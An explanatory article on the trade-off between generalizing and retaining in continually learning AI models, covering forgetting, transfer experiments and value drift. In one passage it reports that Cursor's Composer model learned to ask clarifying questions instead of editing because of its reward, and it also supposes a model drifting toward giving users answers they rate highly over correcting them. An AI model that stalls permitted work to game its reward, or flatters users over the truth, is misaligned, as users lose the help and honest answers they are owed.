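# The trade-off between generalizing and retaining in AI models that keep learning

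## What it means for a learner to generalize, to forget and to have values

Continual learning means learning tasks one after another without starting again from scratch. People do this all their lives, but artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI models, have more trouble with it. A network that has learned one task and then trains on another often becomes much worse at the first, though it can also reuse much of what it learned from the first task to learn the second. The trade-off between generalizing and retaining is the tension between these two effects, and it matters more as companies look for ways to let AI models keep learning after release. Such a model can lose facts and skills, as well as dispositions that its developers trained into it, such as telling users unwelcome news or refusing to help with a crime.

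### How one set of weights holds many tasks

A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts these weights, usually by gradient descent, which compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that does. A large language model has billions of weights. Each one contributes to a great many answers, and as a rule none holds a single fact.

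A network with two weights can show the consequence. Suppose it multiplies its first input by one weight and its second input by the other, and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it solves task A, which is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Task B is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Gradient descent on task B raises the first weight from 1 to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is 0 and its weight has no effect on the error. The network now solves task B, but it outputs 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but nothing in the training on task B pushes the second weight towards −1.

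Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022) explain in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* that a network has a finite set of connections, and that weights that solve a new task may not still solve the old one. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) define the learner's goal as finding weights that minimize L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T, where each term is the average error on one of the T tasks so far. Ordinary training on the newest task reduces only L_T. If the old data are gone, the learner cannot directly measure the other terms.

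### Transfer, interference and the stability-plasticity dilemma

Suppose a French speaker takes up Italian. Both languages give nouns a gender, and both form a past tense from "have" or "be" plus a participle, so *j'ai mangé* becomes *ho mangiato* and *je suis allé* becomes *sono andato*. The learner picks up these patterns with little effort because of transfer, the help that earlier learning gives to learning a new task. After a year in Rome, the same person goes back to a French novel and reads the verb *salir* as "to go up", the meaning of the Italian *salire*, when in French it means "to make dirty". This damage that new learning does to something learned earlier is called interference.

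Both effects come from overlap, but of different kinds. The two past tenses are similar in form and meaning, whereas *salir* and *salire* look alike but require different answers. "Task similarity" can therefore mean similarity in the tasks' inputs, in the answers they require, or in both, and a claim about similar tasks is unclear unless it specifies which.

The learner uses the same understanding of how a past tense works in two languages. This is a rough human counterpart of what researchers call a shared representation, an internal code that a learner uses for several tasks. In a network, such codes form in the layers between input and output. New learning can also improve old skills, as when Italian grammar clears up a point of French. Chen and colleagues call this backward transfer, and they call the more familiar effect, in which old learning helps with new tasks, forward transfer.

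At its most extreme, interference becomes catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on the old task collapses. In the classic demonstration, from 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the addition facts that involve 1 until it got them all right, and then trained it on those that involve 2. The network learned the new facts easily but forgot the old ones almost at once. Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, had already named the underlying problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learner must be plastic enough to learn something new and stable enough to keep what it has learned, and a change that favours one tends to weaken the other. People manage this trade-off better than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. In one experiment that Flesch and colleagues review, human volunteers even learned two tasks better in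 separate blocks, the schedule that makes networks forget.

### What a value is in a language model

A model's values are harder to examine than its French vocabulary. A value here means a lasting disposition to prefer some actions or outcomes over others, whether or not the model has any inner life. Researchers infer this disposition from behaviour on tests. For example, they might give the model a hundred conversations in which a user asserts something false, and count how often it corrects the user. Value drift is a change in such a disposition caused by later learning.

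Suppose the model corrects the user in 95 of the hundred conversations, but in only 60 after training on a new task. At least three different events could cause that drop.

The model may have lost the disposition, as the two-weight network lost task A. Or it may have learned a rival rule, such as "give answers that users rate highly", which overrides the disposition wherever agreeing with the user earns a better rating. The old disposition then remains and still guides the model's answers when the two do not conflict. A third possibility is that the disposition is intact but does not show up in the test. For example, a model just trained to give short answers in a fixed format may have no room in its reply for a correction.

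These cases need different repairs, and testers cannot tell them apart from a single score, though further tests help somewhat. If a few reminder examples restore the old score, the model is less likely to have lost the disposition outright. If the score recovers when the testers reword the questions or allow a longer reply, the disposition was probably there all along. If a rival rule is the cause, the score should fall mainly in conversations where the two rules lead to different answers. None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a model may relearn a disposition quickly because some of it remained, or because that disposition was always easy to learn.

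Drift, as defined here, can be good or bad. A model that trains on careful medical answers might become franker about uncertainty on every topic, and most people would count that as an improvement. Developers also change some values on purpose, for example when a company revises its rules on what the model may discuss or a user wants blunter feedback than last month. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate branch of the field, called continual alignment. They point out that old preferences differ from old facts because a learner has to reweigh preferences that compete with each other, and cannot treat everything from the past as equally worth reusing. A measured drift of zero may therefore mean that the model failed to learn something it should have.

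### How a model gets its skills and values

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. This gives it broad knowledge, but it mostly continues text and follows instructions poorly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers to requests, again by raising the probability of each token in those answers.

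Preference training uses comparisons in which people say which of two answers they like better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgments and use its predictions as a reward. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a second model. Chen and colleagues describe preference training as the stage meant to give a model human values. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem and earns a reward if the attempt passes an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, so no human judge is needed. RLVR suits mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to run.

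Researchers often measure how far such training has moved a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new model's output probabilities with the old model's. It is the sum over all outputs x of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the new model's probability and Q is the old model's. If the old model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and complies otherwise, while the new one refuses half the time, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Identical models have a divergence of zero. During preference training, developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. The divergence depends on the prompts used to measure it, so a model can show almost none on arithmetic and a good deal on requests for advice.

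When a model is trained further after the preference stage, its values correspond to task A, the earlier learning, and whatever it learns next to task B.

### Learning after release

A released model can change through periodic retraining, fine-tuning by customers, continuous updates to its weights, or a written memory, which leaves the weights unchanged. As of late 2026, companies use all four, though very unevenly.

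Developers usually update a deployed model by replacing it. Under OpenAI's retirement schedule as of November 2026, GPT-5 was due to shut down on 11 December and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, with a newer model recommended in place of each. OpenAI advises customers to compare the two models on representative requests before switching. If a successor starts from fresh weights, its training overwrites nothing, but the developer has to instil its values again. If it starts from its predecessor's weights, the developer is doing a slow form of continual learning, with time for tests between versions. Deployed models change little between replacements. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as largely static, with knowledge that stops at a fixed date.

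OpenAI is phasing out the fine-tuning service that let businesses train their own variants of its models on their own examples. In May 2026 it closed the service to organizations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs, but existing variants will run until OpenAI retires their base models. On its own cloud, Microsoft (2026) allows more time for some of the same models. Customers who signed up by the end of March 2026 can keep training GPT-4.1 until the base model retires, and can use the result for a year after that. The software vendor Tessl, writing about OpenAI's decision, noted that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

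Continuous weight updates are the rarest form of continual learning in products, and the one where the trade-off is most severe. The clearest public case is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, which described its method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. A comparison on live users, rather than simulated exercises, showed modest gains. The model's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

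Composer is also a small, real example of drift. Part of its reward depended on the code edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wanted some of this, since a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward. A test that only counted clarifying questions would have scored this change as an increase in caution.

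Several groups want to make weight updates less likely to erase old knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes the *sleep framework*, which adds a separate phase in which a model works new facts into its weights. The paper tests the idea on tasks that include translating new languages learned one after another. This is still research, and the paper says that language models often overwrite earlier skills when they learn new ones in sequence.

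Written memory has spread much faster. The model's weights stay fixed, and the system saves notes that the model reads in later sessions. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the notes are files that developers can export, trace to the session that produced them, roll back or redact. Anthropic reports that agents at the retailer Rakuten made 97% fewer first-pass errors with the feature, but this is a customer's figure on a product page, not the result of a controlled trial. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) added "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns across past sessions and reorganizes the memory, with human approval if the developer wants it. ChatGPT has a feature of the same name. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI was rolling out an improved version that can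 revise memories as time passes, first to paying users in the United States and then to free users.

Judging by these products, AI models in late 2026 usually have fixed weights and a written memory, and are replaced periodically. Much of safety practice depends on this arrangement. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, first given in 2025, warns that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model. If a model were updated as often as Composer, a week-long safety study would describe a version that users had stopped using days before the study ended.

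### Four views

Some researchers and developers think the overlap that lets old learning help with a new task also lets the new task damage old learning, so a learner that generalizes more will, other things equal, retain less. Others think good methods avoid most of this forgetting. The two-weight network had a solution to both tasks, but its training wasn't designed to find it, and a large model has far more room for such solutions. The two groups disagree about whether training can find them with reasonable resources, especially when the old data are no longer available.

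Another view is that values are especially vulnerable to new training because they affect so much of what a model does. Honesty bears on nearly every answer, while a fact about French verbs matters when someone asks about French verbs, so almost any new task will disturb the weights that values depend on. The same breadth could also protect values, if constant use keeps reinforcing them or if the model stores them in many places. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on whether a fall in a test score reflects values that were lost, values that were displaced, or values that the test no longer brings out.

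Finally, some hold that deployed models should not learn by changing their weights at all, and should instead keep what they learn in notes that people can read and delete. This position can be right even if the trade-off is mild, as long as it is hard to monitor. Its weakness is that models may be able to learn some things only by changing their weights, and if those things are valuable enough, companies will want the updates anyway.

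## Evidence that sharing structure has a price

If the overlap that helps a learner with a new task also damages what it learned from the old one, learners who benefit most from earlier learning should also forget the most of it. Changing how much a learner shares between tasks should move both effects in the same direction. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* by giving people and small neural networks the same task. Their experiment is probably the best single piece of evidence that sharing structure damages earlier learning, partly because it included people, who are reputed to avoid such damage.

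### Plants on a dial

Participants learned where six fictional plants grow on a planet by turning a dial to a point on a circle. Each plant had one location in summer and another in winter. The summer locations were random, so participants had to memorize each one. The winter location was always at the same angle from the summer one, say 120° clockwise, and this angle was the rule of task A. Participants set a plant's summer location, saw the right answer, and then set its winter location. Anyone who knew the rule could work out a winter location without having seen it. To check whether people did so, Holton and colleagues withheld the winter answer for one of the six plants throughout.

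After 120 responses (ten rounds of six plants in two seasons), task B began without announcement, with six new plants. The rule linking winter to summer stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for the near group (from 120° to 90° or 150°), and shifted by 180° for the far group (to 300°). After another 120 responses, the original plants came back for a retest. This time participants saw the right answers only for summer, so they could not relearn the winter rule from feedback. Because all three groups got new plants in task B, "similar" here refers only to the answers, and in particular to the rule.

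Accuracy on this task is 1 − (error / 180°). A perfect answer scores 1, an answer on the opposite side of the circle scores 0, and random pointing averages 0.5. Transfer is winter accuracy in the first round of task B minus winter accuracy in the last round of task A. It is usually negative, and a value near zero means almost all the skill carried over.

Interference needs a different measure, because accuracy would hide it. A person in the near group who switched completely to rule B at the retest would miss by only 30° and still score 0.83. Holton and colleagues instead took the angle between each winter response and the summer location that the participant had just seen, and asked whether these angles clustered around rule A or rule B. They fitted a mixture of two von Mises distributions, the circular counterpart of the bell curve:

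(1 − π) × f(angle; rule A, κ) + π × f(angle; rule B, κ)

κ measures how tightly the responses cluster, and π is the interference score, which lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the learner uses only rule B on the old plants. In the "same" group the two rules are identical, so the score has no meaning there.

### Full overwriting in one condition, none in the other

The study paired each of the 305 people in the final sample with a neural network that received the same plants in the same order with the same rules. Networks learn more slowly than people, so each network went through that person's schedule 100 times per phase. Each network had twelve inputs (one per plant), a hidden layer of 50 units, and four outputs for the coordinates of the summer and winter locations, and it kept its weights from task to task.

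All the twins learned both tasks almost perfectly. When the new plants appeared, the near networks lost only about 0.13 more accuracy than the "same" networks, while the far networks lost 0.94 more and had to learn from scratch. At the retest, however, the near networks applied rule B to the original plants, which is catastrophic forgetting of rule A. The far networks went back to rule A without interference.

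Holton and colleagues found the reason in the hidden layer, where the activity produced by one task's plants lies in a flat plane. They measured the angle between the planes for task A and task B. It was 0° in the same and near networks, which had put the new plants into the old plane, and 90° in the far networks, which had built a second plane. The far networks took time to build it, and their error on task B stayed on a plateau before it fell, as it had at the start of task A. The near networks' error fell at once.

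As in the two-weight network, weights whose input is zero do not change, so training on task B does not affect the weights from the old plants to the hidden layer. The damage comes through the second layer, which maps hidden activity to locations for all twelve plants. Gradient descent changes that layer in proportion to the output error times the new plant's hidden activity, h_B. The effect on an old plant with hidden activity h_A is then proportional to the dot product h_B · h_A. If both plants lie in the same plane, the product is generally not zero, and moving the output from rule A to rule B for the new plants moves it for the old ones too. If they lie in perpendicular planes, the product is zero and the old plants' answers do not change.

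A 180° shift makes the planes of outputs required by the two tasks perpendicular. If a plant's summer position is s, its winter position under rule A is Rs, where R is a rotation. A plant with summer position s′ in the far version of task B has the winter position −Rs′. The dot product of the two full outputs is s · s′ − Rs · Rs′, which is always zero because a rotation leaves dot products unchanged. The old plane is therefore of no use for the new task. With a 30° shift, the planes are only 15° apart. This makes the far condition a special case as well as a more distant one. It gives a very clean contrast but little information about rules that differ by, for example, 90°, which require a fuller theory of task similarity.

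### The same pattern in people, but weaker

Holton and colleagues recruited 417 people online, across a first study and a replication, and registered their main hypotheses in advance. They kept 305 after excluding people who used pen and paper or did no better than chance at the end of task A. That left 103 people in the "same" group and 101 in each of the other two.

Transfer in people followed the same pattern as in the networks. When the new plants appeared, the near group kept 0.13 to 0.23 more of its accuracy than the far group, or roughly 23° to 41° less error on the dial. The effect size was d = 0.93, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Between the same and far groups, d was 1.33. The near group's errors also leaned towards the old rule, which suggests that people were applying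 it to the new plants.

Interference was higher in the near group than in the far group by 0.08 to 0.31 (d = 0.53). The effect was similar in each of the two studies (d = 0.55 and 0.50). This is a moderate effect, much smaller than the difference between total loss and no loss seen in the networks.

The result also depends on an exclusion, so it applies only to people who learned both rules. As they had announced in advance, Holton and colleagues left anyone who never learned rule B out of this comparison, since a rule that people have not learned cannot displace another. This removed 21 people from the near group and 7 from the far group. The imbalance makes sense, because someone in the near group who keeps using the old rule is only 30° off and may not notice the change. Still, these people retained task A by failing to learn task B, and counting them as free of interference would make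 the gap between the groups smaller.

### Lumpers and splitters

Most people's interference scores in the near group lay near one end of the scale or the other, not near the average. Of the 80 people in the comparison, 38 (47.5%) answered the retest mostly with rule B, and 42 went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters, after a letter in which Charles Darwin used these words for naturalists who merge species and those who divide them.

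The interference score defines the two groups, so the evidence about them has to come from measures that weren't used to sort them. Holton and colleagues then trained networks in two different ways on the near group's schedules and found much the same profiles.

| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy at the start of task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
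| Winter accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Memory for which half of the study a plant came from | 75.5% | 90.2% | – | – |
| Interference score at the retest | high (by definition) | low (by definition) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Angle between the planes for tasks A and B | – | – | 0.5° | 75° |

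Lumpers' error rose by about 11° when the new plants appeared, and splitters' by about 38° (d = 0.89). Lumpers were also better at inferring the winter location, which they had never been shown (d = 0.62). So the people who lost the old rule had generalized better, both within task A and to task B.

Splitters remembered the individual summer locations better than lumpers did (d = 0.76), which is evidence that they weren't simply paying less attention. Neither group had memorized the locations well, though, given that random pointing would score 0.5. Splitters were also better at saying whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study. At the retest, their answers were more scattered than the lumpers' but centred on the right rule, whereas lumpers consistently followed the wrong one. Holton and colleagues suggest that splitters relied on memory for particular plants.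 If so, some of them retained task A because they had less of a general rule to lose.

The two kinds of network differ only in the size of their first-layer weights before training. In the rich networks, these weights started out tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the hidden units barely responded to the plants at first. Training then built a representation that reduced the error, with the plants arranged around a circle in a plane. This is called rich learning, where a network forms compact features that reflect the structure of the task. In the lazy networks, the weights started out large, with a standard deviation of 2, so each plant already produced its own strong random pattern across the 50 hidden units. Training could leave those patterns mostly unchanged and adjust the second layer until each one produced the right location.

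Random patterns across many units are close to perpendicular, so correcting the answer for one plant barely affects the others. This protects the answers for the old plants during task B. It also means that training on the other five plants teaches the network little about the plant without winter feedback, which is why lazy networks generalize worse. Both kinds of network learned both tasks, and an ordinary test at the end of training would not have distinguished them. They differed only on the held-out plant and at the retest.

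The link between sharing and interference is only a correlation in the human results, but it is more than that in the networks, because the experimenters chose the networks' starting weights. The networks match people in the direction of the effect but not in its size. A rich network's loss of 0.17 equals the loss from applying rule A unchanged to the near version of task B (30° out of 180°), while lumpers lost much less, perhaps because they were already correcting themselves within the first round. Holton and colleagues also simulated three standard methods of protecting old learning, and none matched the splitters as well as lazy networks did.

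### Faster learning, worse multitasking

Sharing structure can also keep a learner from doing two tasks at once. In a 1975 experiment, people learned to repeat speech aloud while typing out a written text, but even after long practice they could hardly type out speech while reading a text aloud. Both pairs of tasks use ears, eyes, voice and fingers. In the first pair, repeating speech can rely on codes for sounds and typing the text on codes for spelling. In the second pair, each task needs both kinds of code, for different words.

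Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, asked why a brain would share codes at all if sharing causes such cross-talk. Their answer is that shared codes are faster to learn. For a simplified linear network they derived the relation

t² ∝ Q / M

where t is the number of training steps needed to learn all the tasks, M is the number of tasks that use the same kind of input, and Q is the largest number of tasks that the network can carry out at once. Suppose four tasks use the same input. If they share one code, Q is 1 and t is proportional to √(1/4), or one half. If each has its own code, Q is 4 and t is proportional to 1. The sharing network learns in half the time but can do only one task at a time. The saving comes from the weights between input and hidden layer, which every task that uses them helps to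 train.

The derivation assumes a network whose designer switches the right pathways on and off by hand. To test whether the trade-off also holds in ordinary nonlinear networks, Musslick and colleagues trained networks on nine tasks, using the starting weights to vary how similar the codes for different tasks were at the start. When the tasks used the same input features, networks that started with more similar codes learned faster but multitasked worse. *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, a longer manuscript by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, reports a correlation of −0.80 between the initial bias towards sharing and multitasking accuracy. When the tasks had no input features in common, the bias no longer sped up learning but still made multitasking worse. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) extends the finding to a deep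 network, in which more practice at multitasking made the codes for different tasks less similar and slowed learning.

The manuscript also describes an experiment in which 21 people saw colour words in coloured letters at different places on a screen. They learned to name the colour of the letters aloud, and to press a key for either the position or the word. When they did one task at a time, they got each right at least 88% of the time on average. When they named the colour while pressing a key for the position, they got both answers right in roughly 70 to 85% of trials. When they named the colour while pressing a key for the word, accuracy fell to between 10 and 33%, and it was lowest when word and colour clashed. Musslick and colleagues argue that people learned the new word task quickly by reusing the code they already use for reading, and that this code interfered with naming the colour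 because it also drives speech.

Cross-talk of this kind ends when one of the tasks stops, and practice at doing both can reduce it, so it is not forgetting. But it has the same cause as in the plant experiment, a code that has to serve two different answers. The multitasking results therefore support the claim that sharing speeds up learning but causes interference. On their own, they would not show that a learner loses anything permanently.

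### How far the evidence reaches

The plant networks are tiny and linear. Holton and colleagues repeated their main results in networks with a simple nonlinearity but left deeper networks to later work. In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, on the same task. A single network showed the most interference in the near condition and with the smallest starting weights. A network with a separate module for each task showed little interference anywhere, but it also transferred little. In lazy networks, modules made hardly any difference. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) report the same result in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, from networks trained on 305 of the original schedules.

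One of these results fits less well. In the single network, accuracy on task A at the retest fell most visibly in the far condition. This is compatible with greater interference in the near condition, because a slip towards a rule 180° away lowers accuracy six times as much as a slip towards one 30° away. But the far networks still got worse at task A, whereas Holton's had not. Korte and colleagues also warn that the size of the starting weights changes training in other ways, so it does not simply switch a network between sharing and separating.

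Larger networks show a related trade-off. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained deep image-recognition networks on successive groups of image classes, varying a setting that runs from lazy (near 0) to rich (1). When a network was trained on all the classes together, richer settings always performed better. When it was trained on them in sequence, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose sharply, and the best final performance came at a setting of about 0.1. This optimum was the same for narrow and wide networks, and above it extra width brought no benefit. However, when the tasks were highly similar and each had many classes, forgetting fell again at very rich settings, apparently because the features learned on the first task worked for the later ones without much change.

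A different network design can weaken the trade-off. Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026), in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, built tasks by pairing a feature to look at, such as colour or shape, with a finger to respond with. They trained networks on some pairings, tested them on the rest, trained them on those too, and then returned to the first set. With three features, three fingers and six pairings in the first set, a plain network got 49% right on unseen pairings. Networks with attention layers, which use the task cue to select which information passes through, got between 66 and 95% and also remembered the old pairings better. With only three pairings in the first set, no network generalized well, though those with attention still forgot less. So a network can generalize and retain better if it can select the relevant parts of a task and has seen enough combinations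 of them. It also helps that the new tasks never contradict the old ones. For example, if red means "left" for the index finger, it means "left" for the middle finger too. Even so, plain networks forgot a good deal.

The evidence on people comes from one online session of about 35 minutes, too short for sleep or the slower processes by which the brain consolidates memories. Participants did the tasks in a single order, although other training schedules can help people retain more. Nobody knows yet whether a person who lumps plants also lumps languages or card games, a limit that Holton and colleagues acknowledge.

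The experiment also did not assign people to be lumpers or splitters, so some other trait, such as a good memory for single items, could explain why splitters showed both weaker transfer and weaker interference. Nor did it record brain activity, so the shared code in lumpers is inferred from behaviour. Other work makes this inference more plausible. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* found interference in both human brains and a neural network when they used overlapping codes for similar but not identical tasks. Holton and colleagues also cite a study in which mice with more separate neural codes suffered less interference. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* comes closer to an experiment on sharing itself, because the researchers intervened in the brain, but its title mentions only the benefit.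 To show in the same way that sharing causes forgetting, researchers would have to increase the overlap and find that people then forget more of what they learned before.

Extending the result from plants to values is the largest extrapolation. Participants had known the angle between summer and winter, a neutral fact, for at most about fifteen minutes, and nothing else in their lives depended on it. A language model's honesty comes from far more training and is used far more widely, so it may not behave like the plant rule. The group whose six new plants followed the original rule still used that rule at the retest, so the new learning did no visible damage. By analogy, learning to program from examples that frankly report failed tests would probably not make a model less honest.

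Cases where the new task rewards something else are harder. Holton's networks overwrote a rule when the new one differed from it by 30° and kept it when the difference was 180°, but there is no comparable measure of how far apart two dispositions are. Honesty and pleasing users seem similar because they usually lead to the same answer, but when they differ they can require opposite answers.

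## How similarity between tasks determines forgetting

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a learner forgets more when its new task resembles the old one. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found both results using the same collection of photographs. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, and then trained it on a second pair. It forgot less of the first pair when the second pair was also objects than when it was animals. But when a network had first learned two animal and two object categories together, further training on objects made it forget the object categories more than the animal ones.

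The two results are consistent if we distinguish similarity between the tasks' inputs from similarity between the answers they require, and also consider how the network represents the inputs. A learner with only two examples is enough to show why inputs and answers matter separately.

### Two examples at an angle

Suppose a learner's answer is the dot product of its weights and its input, as in the two-weight network. Task A has a single input a, and task B has a single input b. Both are vectors of length 1, and the angle between them is θ. One set of weights, w*, gives the right answers to both tasks, so the tasks don't conflict. The learner starts with all its weights at zero and trains on each task until no error is left.

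Gradient descent moves the weights only in the direction of the input in use. After task A the learner has found the part of w* that lies along a, and knows nothing about the rest. Let u be the size of the part at right angles to a, in the plane of the two inputs. The input b reaches a distance of cos θ along a, where the learner is already right, and sin θ in the other direction, where it is ignorant. Its starting error on B is therefore

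u × sin θ

To remove this error, gradient descent adds b × u sin θ to the weights. The dot product of a and b is cos θ, so the answer on A moves by

u × sin θ × cos θ

The answer on A was correct before this movement, so all of the movement is error. Researchers usually square the error, which gives a forgetting of u² × sin²θ × cos²θ. The values below are for u = 1.

| Angle between inputs | Starting error on B | Share of the correction that reaches A | Squared forgetting of A |
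|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The damage to A is the error the learner has to correct on B, multiplied by the overlap between the inputs. When the inputs are 10° apart, nearly the whole correction carries over to A, but there is very little to correct. At 80° there is a lot to correct, but little of it carries over. Forgetting peaks in between, at 45°, which is also the angle between the two inputs of the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (1, 0).

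The starting error also shows how much task A has helped. At 10° the learner has almost solved task B before training on it, and it then forgets very little of task A. So when the answers agree, close similarity brings most of the benefit of sharing with little forgetting, and forgetting is greatest at moderate similarity.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version, in which each task has many examples. Two sets of inputs then have several angles between them. The learner retains task A whatever the labels are if and only if each angle is 0° or 90°. The proof assumes that one set of weights could solve all the tasks, and that the learner trains on each task until its error is zero.

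Repetition changes which angle is worst. If the learner alternates between A and B, its squared forgetting after n rounds is u² × sin²θ × (cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹. Between the first and tenth rounds, this falls from 0.25 to about a millionth at 45°, but only from 0.03 to 0.017 at 10°, where each round corrects very little. The worst angle after ten rounds is about 13°, and it keeps shrinking with more rounds. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about similar tasks only because one repeated the tasks more often.

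A long series of tasks can cause far more forgetting than any single switch between tasks. Evron and colleagues proved that a learner can forget almost everything if it sees each task once, neighbouring tasks are similar, and the last task is nearly at right angles to most of the earlier ones. The two-dimensional learner shows how this happens. If it jumps directly from input a to one at 90°, it forgets nothing. If it gets there in nine steps of 10°, its squared forgetting of A is 0.76, three times the worst that one step can cause, even though no task in the series contradicts any other. The learner's remaining error is always at right angles to the latest input, so as the input turns away from a, the error turns towards a, and the small steps hardly shrink it on the way.

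### When the inputs match and the answers do not

The two tasks have so far had the same right answer. If the right answer is instead 1 on task A and −1 on task B, whatever the angle θ between their inputs, the learner outputs cos θ on B after learning A. Correcting this error of 1 + cos θ changes its output on A by cos θ × (1 + cos θ). Squared forgetting is now greatest when the inputs are most alike, falling from 4 at 0° to 3.82 at 10°, 1.46 at 45°, 0.04 at 80° and 0 at 90°.

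At 0°, the learner's answer on A flips from 1 to −1, and no weights could satisfy both tasks. At 10°, some weights do satisfy both, but they have a component of about −11.4 perpendicular to a. Gradient descent stops at the nearest weights that solve B, so it never reaches them. The damage is still the overlap between the inputs times the error corrected. More similar inputs always increase the overlap, but they reduce the error when the answers agree and increase it when the answers conflict.

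Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked this out for whole tasks. In his model, a few hidden variables generate both the input and the right answer. The hidden variables might be the position and speed of a ball, for example, with a camera picture as the input and a catching movement as the answer. A new camera angle changes the inputs, and a new style of catching changes the answers. He writes ρa for the correlation between the two tasks' ways of producing inputs and ρb for the correlation between their ways of producing answers. For a linear network with far more inputs than hidden variables, and with unlimited data, he derived

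transfer = ρa × (2ρb − ρa)

retention = 1 − ρa² × (ρa² − 2ρaρb + 1)

A transfer of 1 means the network learned task B just by training on task A, and 0 means that training on task A didn't help with task B. A retention of 1 means the network forgot nothing about task A, and 0 means it does no better on task A than an untrained network.

| Inputs (ρa) | Answers (ρb) | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
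| Identical (1) | Identical (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Half correlated (0.5) | Identical (1) | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Unrelated (0) | Identical (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Identical (1) | Half correlated (0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Identical (1) | Unrelated (0) | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the network has twice the error of an untrained one, even though the answers are unrelated, not opposed. Transfer also suffers, because familiar inputs produce large outputs that are usually wrong for the new task. For a given similarity of answers, transfer is greatest when the inputs are exactly as similar as the answers, and it falls if the inputs are more similar than that.

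When two tasks have identical answers, retention is lowest when their inputs are half correlated, as in the two-example learner. According to the formula, once the correlation between answers, ρb, falls below about 0.96, retention is lowest when the inputs are identical, and below about 0.94 it no longer dips at intermediate input similarity. In this theory, the often repeated finding that intermediate similarity is the most harmful therefore holds only for tasks whose answers agree almost perfectly.

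Hiratani tested the theory on a nonlinear network with one hidden layer and a standard collection of handwritten digits. When he shuffled the pixels and kept the answers, the network retained the first task well. When he kept the pixels and changed the answers, both transfer and retention fell below zero. The dip at intermediate input similarity also appeared but disappeared after long training. He points out that many tests of continual learning only shuffle pixels, which in his theory is a fairly harmless change. A method that does well on such a test may do much worse when familiar inputs require new answers.

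### Similarity depends on how the network represents its inputs

The near condition of the plant experiment also combined high overlap with different answers, but old and new plants shared no inputs, so the overlap was in the hidden layer. Ramasesh and colleagues found something similar in deep image networks. Between the first task and the second, activity barely changed in layers near the input but changed a good deal in those near the output. Resetting the last few layers to their earlier weights restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the first few helped much less.

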